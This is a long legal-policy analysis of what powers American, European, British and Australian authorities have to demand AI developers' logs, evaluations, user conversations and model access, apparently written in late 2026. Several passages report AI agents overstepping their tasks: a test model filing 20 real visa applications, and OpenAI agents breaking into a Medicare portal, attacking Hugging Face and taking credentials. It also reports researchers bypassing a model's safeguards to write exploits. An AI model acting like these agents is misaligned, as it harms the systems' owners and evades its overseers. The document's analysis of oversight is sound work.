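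On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice that a company needs a licence for a particular activity. BIS can send one without first publishing a rule. It used one in 2022 to stop Nvidia selling certain chips to China and Russia. Lutnick's letter covered Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public a few days earlier, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could not use either model without a licence, inside or outside the United States.

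According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) traces the order to researchers at Amazon who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models could do the same, and more than 80 cyber-security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

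On June 26, the government let a limited set of vetted users return to Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to give the government access to future frontier models before release, to quickly share information about ways around its safeguards, and to report malicious activity. It also set aside computing power for joint research and added a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

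As Anthropic described it, the order restricted who could use the models and did not demand any files. The government got its continuing access through the settlement. BIS would have struggled to get most of that access under its ancillary power to inspect export records.

### Whether the order was lawful

The government did not publish the order, so at first Just Security could only infer that it rested on the export statute. An essay for the Harvard Law Review blog identified the two provisions that the Commerce Department had cited. One of them, 15 CFR 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China and Russia. But Lutnick's order applied to foreign nationals from every country, and he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued the government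 later in June.

The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), suits the government better. It lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, expressly including by notifying a particular person that a licence is required. But the technology must first be identified through a process that involves several agencies and allows public comment. Officials are very unlikely to have completed that process for Fable 5 in the few days after its release. They might argue that a broader identification of AI was enough, since BIS sought comments in 2018 on a list of candidate technologies that included AI.

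The government's strongest practical argument is urgency. If officials believed that anyone could use a public model to break into computer networks, they had good reason to act before writing a rule. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is highly critical of the administration, but it conceded that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. The order also produced a result, because CAISI independently tested Anthropic's new filter and found it extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's objection about weaker models is still a good one, since restricting one product does little if attackers can switch to another.

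Critics objected more broadly to the use of export controls. The R Street Institute argued that such controls work only where officials can track physical goods. Tech Policy Press considered the choice of export controls and the precedent it set more important than the dispute over the models themselves. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

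The Center for American Progress went further and called the result a licensing system that Congress had not authorised. That is only partly right legally, because Congress did authorise licences for exports, and Anthropic needed one only for foreign users. The order worked as a ban on domestic release because the company couldn't tell foreign users from Americans. A developer that could verify nationality could keep serving Americans under the same order, and Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship data.

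A developer would find it difficult to contest such an order. Congress exempted decisions under the export statute from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that companies use to challenge agencies. A company could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but courts seldom accept the first argument when review under the Act is unavailable. Wilfully breaching the export rules is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing.

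### Access by agreement

A developer consents to access when it lets officials see something that no law requires it to show them. Consent can give an agency much more than compulsory process would. Officials can test an unreleased model or watch a training run if the developer agrees, but a subpoena for existing documents wouldn't let them do either. The developer chooses what to show and can usually withdraw. It must still be truthful, because knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime even if the agency had no right to an answer.

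CAISI tests models by agreement with developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test their models before and after release. Ball and Frazier proposed adding a voluntary test to this arrangement, two or three weeks before each release. CAISI would warn the federal cyber-security agency about dangerous models, and that agency could pay for stronger defences. They expected developers to take part because none would want to be blamed for a wave of attacks after refusing a test.

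President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, created a voluntary framework under which developers of "covered frontier models" could give the government access for up to 30 days before release. A group led by the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were covered. The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but kept it secret.

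De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepted that reviewing such models before release was reasonable in principle, since governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. But she objected to unlimited discretion and wanted published criteria for which models are covered, a firm deadline after which the developer could release its model, and an appeal. Without those, a developer can't tell in advance what it is agreeing to.

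### How voluntary the framework is

Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad release.

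No law required OpenAI to wait, and nobody has published a threat against it. But it had just seen the government take a competitor's models offline in one evening. De Mooy thought developers had probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying. World Socialist Web Site (2026) quoted an unnamed official who reportedly described the new arrangement to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". The site is hostile to the administration and to the AI companies, but the phrase is hard to reconcile with the clause in Trump's order.

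American law on police searches suggests how a judge might approach the problem. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), a woman let officers into her house after they told her they had a warrant. The Supreme Court held that she had not consented, because she had only submitted to a claim of legal authority. Courts are generally more willing to accept consent when police truthfully say that they will apply for a warrant they have grounds to get. By analogy, if a developer opens its records because officials mention a lawful export order, its consent is probably valid, even if the choice was hard. If the order would be unlawful, the consent is much more doubtful. The legality of the June order therefore affects the validity of the later agreements too.

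The evidence doesn't show that the government restricts models because developers refuse to cooperate. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had given officials a preview of its model before release and worked with them on the risks, but still received the order. No developer is publicly known to have declined a review and suffered for it. Companies can't know how much cooperation is enough, and that uncertainty may put as much pressure on them as an explicit rule would. On August 3, five senators asked the administration which legal powers it intended to use and how a company could challenge a restriction.

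Access under the framework is formally voluntary for now, but a company about to start selling a model would probably find it hard to refuse. A court might never have to decide the point, because a developer that has agreed to a review has little reason to sue over it.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on September 29, is another voluntary arrangement. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. In the one-page accord, they promised internal controls to stop models gaining unintended access to computer systems, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee both. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the text mentions turning these steps into law only "over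 time".

None of the four promises gives an agency a right to see records, and the auditors report to each company's own board. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, after meeting with the companies on December 3, the White House announced that the companies would hire auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31. The audits should still create documents that an agency with a subpoena could later demand.

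The Accord could also help the FTC, which could investigate a company for deception if it promised an independent audit and did not arrange one. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) suggested that voluntary commitments like the Accord's can come to shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

### "Not optional"

On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website between May and August. The department processed none of them. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

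The next day, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, announced that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement. The statement cites no statute, regulation or executive order, and sets no penalty. The only source of obligation it mentions is a "memorandum of understanding" with the frontier companies, presumably the Accord, which is voluntary.

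*Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) is the leading case on presidential orders that no statute authorizes. During the Korean War, President Truman feared that a strike would stop steel production and ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. He relied on his general powers as President and commander-in-chief. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and found that neither authorized the seizure.

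In 1952, the Defense Production Act already allowed the government to seize property, but only under conditions it had not met. The government's lawyers complained that the procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis. Officials who want incident reports today have a similar choice. They could use section 705 or section 6(b) and accept their limits, or announce a duty and hope that companies comply.

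Judges now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown*. He thought a President's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress was silent, and weakest when Congress opposed it. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes, which counted against Truman. Recent bills in Congress would require AI companies to report incidents, but a bill that hasn't passed is weaker evidence of what Congress wants than a proposal it has rejected. The Force's demand therefore probably belongs in Jackson's middle category.

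The government could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) in reply. The Supreme Court upheld the suspension of Americans' legal claims under President Carter's settlement with Iran, although no statute expressly allowed it, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. Presidents have no comparable history of ordering private companies to report software failures. The administration can also fairly claim that it must protect its own systems. That would justify blocking a developer's models from government websites, or a criminal investigation with grand jury subpoenas if an AI agent broke into one, but not a general duty to report every incident to the White House.

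A company that ignored the statement would therefore break no law. The President can still direct his own officials, and his agencies can use the statutes they administer. He can also require incident reports in contracts with developers that sell to the government. The Institute for Law & AI thought courts would probably uphold safety conditions in federal contracts, though several appeals courts blocked Biden's attempt to use contracts to require vaccinations. Such conditions would not bind a developer that does not sell to the government.

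The Force's later conduct also suggests that the duty did not yet exist. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on October 15. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. On October 17, the Force's chairman, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

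As of November 12, the Force was still setting its reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reported that officials had also urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber-security incidents for 12 months to encourage reporting. An administration with a firm legal power to demand the reports would have less need to offer companies an incentive to provide them.

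### The four demands, by order and by request

Export and emergency powers are poorly suited to demanding the logs of this incident. OpenAI's agents attacked an American company during OpenAI's own test, and the logs show no obvious export. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had reason to suspect that an agent had sent controlled hacking tools to a server abroad, it could ask for the parts of the logs showing this. The Force's statement adds no power to obtain the rest. OpenAI could voluntarily hand over all ten days of logs, but officials would then depend on the company to choose the files, as METR did.

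The government has more leverage to demand evaluation results when a model needs an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security can ask an applicant for technical information and reject the application if it isn't satisfied, so a developer that wanted foreign customers would have good reason to supply its dangerous-capability results. An unreleased model that stays with American staff in the United States needs no licence. Under Executive Order 14409, officials can run their own tests on such a model if the developer agrees, but they have no right to all of the developer's results.

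BIS could not use the export statute to collect three months of all users' conversations. American users' chats are not exports, and foreign users' chats are exports only on the disputed theory that some answers contain controlled technology. That theory would support a demand only for the exchanges containing that technology. The emergency statute would not support the collection either, because it denies the President power to regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value. Even if collecting communications does not count as regulating them, he would still need a connection to a foreign transaction. A developer might agree to hand over conversations, but it would be doing so without its users' consent.

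The export rules require companies to keep records and produce them on request, and the emergency statute lets officials require reports while a transaction is under way, but neither gives officials continuous access to training that takes place entirely within the country. A developer can agree to provide such access. Anthropic's June commitments already include continuing access to new models before release, though not to its logs. If the company withdrew that access, the government could not sue it under the export statute for the missing information. It could only try to reimpose the controls, and it would need to show that export law applied to the models' foreign users.

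## General powers of European, British and Australian regulators over AI developers

Much of the American argument is about whether an old statute grants a power at all. European and British regulators face that question less often, because legislatures wrote most of their statutes in the past decade and named equipment, premises or algorithms in them. A developer that wants to resist will usually argue that the regulator is using a power it has for the wrong purpose. For example, a privacy authority with the power to inspect a data centre may not use it just to find out whether a model can design a virus.

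### Personal data in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs what organisations do with information about identifiable people. Each EU country has at least one authority that enforces it. Under Article 58(1), the authority can:

- order a company to provide any information the authority requires for its tasks;
- carry out data-protection audits;
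- obtain access to all personal data and other information necessary for those tasks;
- enter premises and get access to data-processing equipment, following EU and national procedure.

The authority can demand access without a complaint or a suspicion of wrongdoing. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is a far more serious penalty for a frontier developer than the fines under section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

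An authority can demand information that is not itself personal data. If it wants to know whether a chatbot leaks private details, it can ask for the settings, staff messages and test results that would show this. But its tasks all concern data protection. Article 57 requires authorities to follow developments in technology only "insofar as they have an impact on the protection of personal data". That wording covers a test of whether strangers can make a model recite someone's medical history, but not a test of whether it can explain how to make a nerve agent.

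Italy's authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry into OpenAI on its own initiative after press reports of a fault in ChatGPT on March 20, 2023, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (Garante Privacy, 2024). Ten days later, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data. It sent OpenAI requests for information on April 4 and October 6, 2023, which OpenAI answered on May 19 and November 20, according to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which later heard the case. Such requests normally rest on Article 58(1) and a matching article of the Italian privacy code.

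In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not shown a legal basis for training its models on personal data and had not reported the March breach to the Garante. The Rome court annulled the decision on March 18, 2026, on jurisdictional grounds unrelated to these findings. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary on February 15, 2024, three weeks after the Garante began formal proceedings, and the court held that the Garante should then have passed the case to Ireland. The Garante argued that the rule covered only continuing breaches, but the judge found no legal basis for that distinction.

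The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reported. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described the annulled decision as the only final decision in Europe about the period when ChatGPT launched.

The ruling doesn't suggest that the information requests were unlawful. The judge accepted that the Garante had started its case properly, and it had obtained OpenAI's answers by then. But a developer can change which authority leads an investigation by opening an office during it. Unless a higher court disagrees, the Italian and French authorities will usually have to go through the Irish authority to get records about OpenAI's processing across Europe.

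A developer with no EU office can't use the one-stop shop, but it might not answer regulators' questions. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it used the data for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply. The Garante then ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante could exclude DeepSeek's service from the market, but it still didn't have the records.

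### Platforms and search engines

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must assess and reduce "systemic" risks such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises them directly and has three main powers to get at their records:

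- Article 67 lets it demand information from the company, and from any other business that may know about a suspected breach. A company that ignores a formal decision or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover.
- Article 69 lets it inspect premises, copy records, and require access to and explanations of IT systems, algorithms and data handling.
- Article 72 lets it monitor compliance without suspecting a breach. It can order access to databases and algorithms, and make the company keep documents.

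The Commission must state the purpose of a formal demand. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), a competition case about a similarly worded power, the EU's Court of Justice annulled a very long questionnaire because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely. A demand for "all safety records" would also risk annulment.

The Commission used these powers after Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X, produced sexualised images of real people, including children. On January 8, 2026, it ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. The Commission had not yet opened an investigation into Grok, and The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* reported that the order was preventive. The order extended a 2025 order about X's algorithms, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission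 has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*.

The European Commission opened its formal investigation of X on January 26. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether X sent it a special risk report before doing so (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still undecided on December 3, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). The retention order would not last beyond December unless the Commission extended it again.

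Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed mentioned Grok. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", which the DSA also requires X to assess. X could argue that Grok is neither because it comes from a separate company. That argument would matter more for routine monitoring under Article 72, which applies to the designated service, than under Article 67, which lets the Commission question other businesses about a suspected breach by X.

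On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT a very large online search engine, with extra duties due to start by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reported that the Commission will be able to investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and any related systems.

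The designation rests on ChatGPT's ability to search the web, which OpenAI says about 159 million people in the EU use each month, but many conversations involve no search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system. It also argues that the Commission can examine the underlying model anyway, because the model's training affects which sources a search answer cites. That argument seems right for tests of how the model handles election news or medical questions, but it is a weak reason to demand the logs of agents that broke out of a cyber-security test, since those agents were not answering users' searches.

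### Information notices in Britain

Britain's data-protection regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has similar powers to its EU counterparts. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the ICO can issue an information notice requiring an organisation that handles personal data to supply information the ICO reasonably needs for its data-protection work. When investigating a suspected breach, it can send such a notice to anyone, including a cloud company or an outside evaluator. An assessment notice lets officials visit, examine documents and equipment, interview staff and observe the processing of personal data. The maximum penalty for ignoring either notice is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

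The Online Safety Act 2023 gives even broader technical powers to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The Act requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from some legal content. Ofcom can send an information notice to a service, or to anyone else who appears to have information it needs to do its work under the Act. It can require a company to generate new information, perform a test, or let officials watch remotely, in real time, how its systems and algorithms operate. The remote viewing power is the clearest express power to demand a form of live access in the general statutes considered so far.

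The Act doesn't cover every chatbot. As Parliament passed it, the main duties applied to a chatbot if it searched several websites or let users share content with one another, so a model that only talked to one user at a time could fall outside them. Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over Grok's images. It has since moved to deciding whether X broke its duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*. Its findings included that Grok would still make sexualised images of people when users said those people had not consented. Ofcom could act against X because the images appeared on its social network. It would have had more trouble with a chatbot that sent the same images privately.

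### Who could demand test results without personal data?

The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the British body best able to interpret dangerous-capability tests. Ministers created it in 2023 without an Act of Parliament, and it tests developers' models by agreement. Parliament doesn't appear to have given it any power to compel since then, so it can't send an information notice to a developer that declines to share an unreleased model.

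The institute also could not have the ICO or Ofcom send a notice on its behalf, because each regulator must use its powers for its own functions, and a British court can set aside a notice that serves another purpose. Results from a biological-weapons test would normally contain no personal data, so the ICO would have little reason to request them. Ofcom could ask whether a search chatbot gives people illegal terrorist material, but its duties concern services that people in Britain use, not models still in a laboratory.

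Three other routes are possible. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, can demand information to find out whether a business has misled its customers. If a developer had advertised test results, the authority could ask for them, much as the FTC could in the United States. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can require information when they review the purchase of a sensitive business, and AI is among the sectors the Act covers. If a buyer were interested in a British AI laboratory, ministers could have a reason to ask what its newest model can do. The chair of a statutory public inquiry can also compel documents, but ministers would have to set up the inquiry first, which they normally do only after something has gone badly wrong.

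None of these powers lets a minister demand results only because a new model might be dangerous. Britain could therefore have the experts it needs in one office and the legal powers in another, with no lawful way to combine them before a model is released.

### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that the company had set to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The government agency involved was at first unaware of the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed what followed from almost 100 pages of official emails and texts that a minister tabled on November 23.

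OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, during its review of past agent runs. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, nearly three months after the breach. It sent the message at 2:42 a.m. to an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff did not see it until the next afternoon. The agency confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach on September 19, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it five days later.

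According to OpenAI's email, the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, and offered a briefing and "supporting evidence". The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, asked OpenAI for more detail, while Services Australia searched its own logs to check the company's account. As in the Hugging Face case, those logs covered only activity on the victim's systems.

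Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on October 6. Sam Altman had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said OpenAI knew of no further incidents involving Australian websites. The committee learned that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and that it had reported a later hack to New South Wales within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

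The hearing therefore obtained an apology, some admissions and OpenAI's support for mandatory reporting. It is not known to have obtained the agent's logs. Several statutes might have compelled them, but each one fits this incident imperfectly:

| Statute | What officials could do | Difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes Act 1914 | Get a warrant to search for evidence of an offence, such as unauthorised access to data | Somebody must have known that the access was unauthorised, and the logs are probably in the United States |
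| Privacy Act 1988 | Demand information and documents from anyone, for a privacy investigation | No evidence that the agent saw personal information |
| Competition and Consumer Act 2010 | Demand documents and testimony about a suspected breach of consumer law | The victim was a government agency, so officials would need a misleading claim to OpenAI's customers |
| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | Demand information from those who own or run critical systems | OpenAI didn't own or run the portal |
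| Cyber Security Act 2024 | Have a review board examine an incident and demand documents from those involved | The board works only after the emergency response ends |

The last of these looks the most promising. The 2024 Act created the Cyber Incident Review Board to investigate serious incidents without assigning blame. The board can examine an incident involving new or complex technology if understanding it would help Australia prepare for others, and an AI agent breaking into a government website is an obvious candidate. The board's chair can require documents if a voluntary request fails. The penalties for refusing are small for a company of OpenAI's size, but an open refusal would be awkward because OpenAI had just apologised to Parliament.

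A criminal investigation would give police stronger powers but raise a harder legal question. The basic offence of unauthorised access applies only if a person or company intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI would say nobody there meant the agent to break in. Prosecutors could reply that Australian law lets them attribute a state of mind to a company whose culture tolerated the conduct. Police would also need American help to get the logs. An agreement between Australia and the United States lets police send some orders straight to American communications companies, but only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the maximum for the basic access offence is two.

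None of these powers would have helped between June and September, when only OpenAI had reason to suspect a breach, because an agency can't demand the records of an incident it doesn't know about. The government is considering mandatory reporting for this reason, and it may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### The four demands in Europe, Britain and Australia

European and British privacy regulators would find it harder to get the incident logs than their broad powers suggest. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took users' credentials, and credentials linked to a person are personal data. But the GDPR and its British version apply only if the processing is connected with a company's local establishment, or with offering services to people there or monitoring their behaviour. OpenAI could argue that an internal test in America had no such connection. A regulator might still get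 the logs if it had evidence that the test was part of developing a product for European users. Australia's review board would have a better claim to them if the agents had attacked an Australian company, because its power depends on the incident rather than on personal data.

The European Commission could obtain part of what the evaluation demand covers. From January 2027, the DSA may require OpenAI to assess the risks of adding a new model to ChatGPT's search function before releasing it, and the Commission can ask how OpenAI tested the system. The DSA lists public security among the risks, and the Commission could argue that this includes a model's help with weapons. It couldn't make that argument about a model that OpenAI uses only internally. In Britain, Ofcom could ask for tests relevant to its duties, and the consumer regulator could ask for tests that a developer had advertised, but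 neither could reliably get all the results. Australian regulators would have much the same problem.

Privacy regulators have the most explicit power to demand users' conversations, since Article 58(1) of the GDPR mentions access to "all personal data". They could use it to check, for example, whether a developer trains on chats that users had asked it to delete. But EU law also requires their measures to be necessary and proportionate, and a sample or the deletion records would usually be enough. Ofcom and the European Commission would have to explain why they needed three months of everyone's conversations to check how a service handles illegal content. A British or Australian official who used any of these statutes to obtain the conversations and look for unknown criminals would be using it for the wrong purpose.

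A demand for continuous access has a firmer basis here than in the American statutes, at least for models already in public use. Ofcom can watch a regulated service's systems in real time. In January 2025, the Commission asked X for access to some technical interfaces to study directly how posts spread. Both regulators would still need to show that each demand relates to their duties, and a permanent feed would be harder to justify than a few weeks of observation. OpenAI's new monitoring also weakens the objection that a live view of training would take too much work to build. But neither regulator's statute covers the training of a model that no one outside the company uses, and the ICO could observe a training run only to check how the developer handled personal data.

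## American disputes over general powers and bulk records

British officials can watch some companies' systems in real time because Parliament explicitly gave Ofcom that power. American agencies have often lacked such explicit authority and have instead collected records under a general power to demand them, which they read as broadly as they could. Several of the resulting disputes concern bulk records, meaning records about many people or transactions, most of them under no suspicion. These disputes are probably the best guide to how an American court would treat a similar claim to AI logs.

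### The unnamed taxpayer

In *United States v. Bisceglia* (1975), the Supreme Court interpreted two sections of the tax code. Section 7601 directs revenue officials to "inquire after and concerning all persons" who may owe tax. Section 7602 lets them examine records that may be relevant to someone's tax liability and summon anyone they think proper to produce those records.

In November 1970, a bank in Middlesboro, Kentucky, sent the Federal Reserve two shipments of $100 bills, with $20,000 in each shipment. The bills were paper-thin and falling apart, as if they had been stored badly for years. The bank had sent only 218 bills of that denomination in the previous 11 months. The Federal Reserve told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which suspected that the owner had been hiding money from tax. Bank employees couldn't tell an IRS agent where the bills had come from, so the agent issued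 a "John Doe" summons, a demand for records about a person he could not name.

This use of the power became public because the bank's vice president refused to comply and the IRS took him to court. The trial judge narrowed the summons to deposit slips for large cash deposits made during one month, then enforced it. An appeals court reversed the decision, reasoning that the IRS had to identify a taxpayer first.

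The Supreme Court ruled for the IRS by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the words "all persons" did not require a name, and noted that tax evaders don't usually identify themselves. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed but stressed that the decision was narrow. The IRS was investigating a real event, almost certainly with one person or business behind it, and was not "researching some general problem". Justice Potter Stewart dissented. The majority relied on judges to prevent abuse, but he thought they could prevent very little without a measurable standard to apply.

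Congress supplied a standard the following year. Under 26 U.S.C. 7609(f), the IRS must now go to a judge before it serves a John Doe summons on a third party, and must show that:

- the summons relates to a particular person or an identifiable group;
- there is a reasonable basis for believing that they may have broken a tax law;
- the information is not readily available elsewhere.

These conditions still allow very large demands. In 2016, the IRS sought three years of records on the American customers of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. A federal judge in California enforced a narrower version of the summons in 2017, limited mainly to customers who had bought, sold, sent or received at least $20,000 worth of cryptocurrency in a year. That still covered more than 14,000 people and 8.9 million transactions. Congress tightened the rule again in 2019 by requiring the IRS to tailor such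 summonses narrowly to the suspected breach.

In its 1984 Supreme Court brief in *Tiffany Fine Arts, Inc. v. United States*, the Justice Department argued that the conditions don't apply when the IRS summons a company that is itself under investigation, even if the records will also help it investigate the company's customers. The Court agreed in 1985, provided that all the records were relevant to the company's own taxes. The AI equivalent would be an agency collecting users' records while investigating the developer itself.

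### A power that immigration officials could not borrow

The immigration statute in the Ninth Circuit's *Peters v. United States* (1988) let officers demand documents concerning "any matter which is material and relevant to the enforcement" of the immigration laws, which looked about as broad as the power in the tax code.

In 1984, an immigration officer asked to see the tenant files of a camp in Walla Walla, Washington, that housed about 150 farmworking families. He said he wanted to keep undocumented immigrants out of subsidised housing. The camp refused, and he then sent its manager, Diana Peters, a subpoena for all records that would identify the residents. She refused that too, and as in *Bisceglia*, the demand became public because of a refusal.

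The trial judge found nothing in the statute that forbade a John Doe subpoena, but he borrowed a condition from the tax code and asked the officer to show a reasonable basis. The officer swore that he had arrested about 300 undocumented people at the camp in 11 years, including 19 in 1984. The judge ordered Peters to comply.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the order. It accepted that the officers had wide powers, but would not infer this power when Congress had neither granted it specifically nor provided safeguards. It repeated a Supreme Court warning that carrying powers over from one agency to another is "treacherous business". The immigration service could not cite an earlier case in which it had used its subpoenas this way, and had not shown that it needed all the files.

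The court's inference from section 7609(f) is weak. That section restricted a power the Supreme Court had already found in general statutory language, rather than creating the John Doe summons, so the absence of a similar section from another agency's statute doesn't prove that the agency lacks the power. The court's stronger argument was the contrast between the tax code's instruction to inquire after "all persons" and the immigration statute, which had no similar instruction. The facts were also different. The IRS wanted to know who was behind two strange deposits, while the immigration officer wanted everybody's file to see who might be in the country unlawfully.

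Congress later reorganised the immigration subpoena power but did not add a John Doe version.

### Nearly every telephone call

From 1998, the FBI could obtain a few kinds of business records for intelligence investigations if it had specific facts suggesting that the records concerned a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, dropped that condition and extended the power to "any tangible things". Amendments in 2006 required the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe that the things were "relevant to an authorized investigation (other than a threat assessment)". A threat assessment is a preliminary inquiry that agents can open without any particular facts to support it.

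The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and usually hears only from the government, decides whether to grant these orders. In May 2006, it accepted that section 215 covered telephone records in bulk. Phone companies then had to send the National Security Agency (NSA) daily records of which numbers had called which, when and for how long, but not of what anyone said.

The NSA kept the records for up to five years. Analysts could search them only by starting from a number that officials reasonably suspected of a link to a particular terrorist group. A search returned that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 40 contacts, one search could reach more than 65,000 numbers. Fewer than 300 starting numbers met the test in 2012.

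*On the Bulk Collection of Tangible Things* (2014) points out that journalists had reported the collection of phone records, and people had sued over it, before the government admitted to it. The government did so only after June 5, 2013, when the *Guardian* published a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor.

#### The government's case

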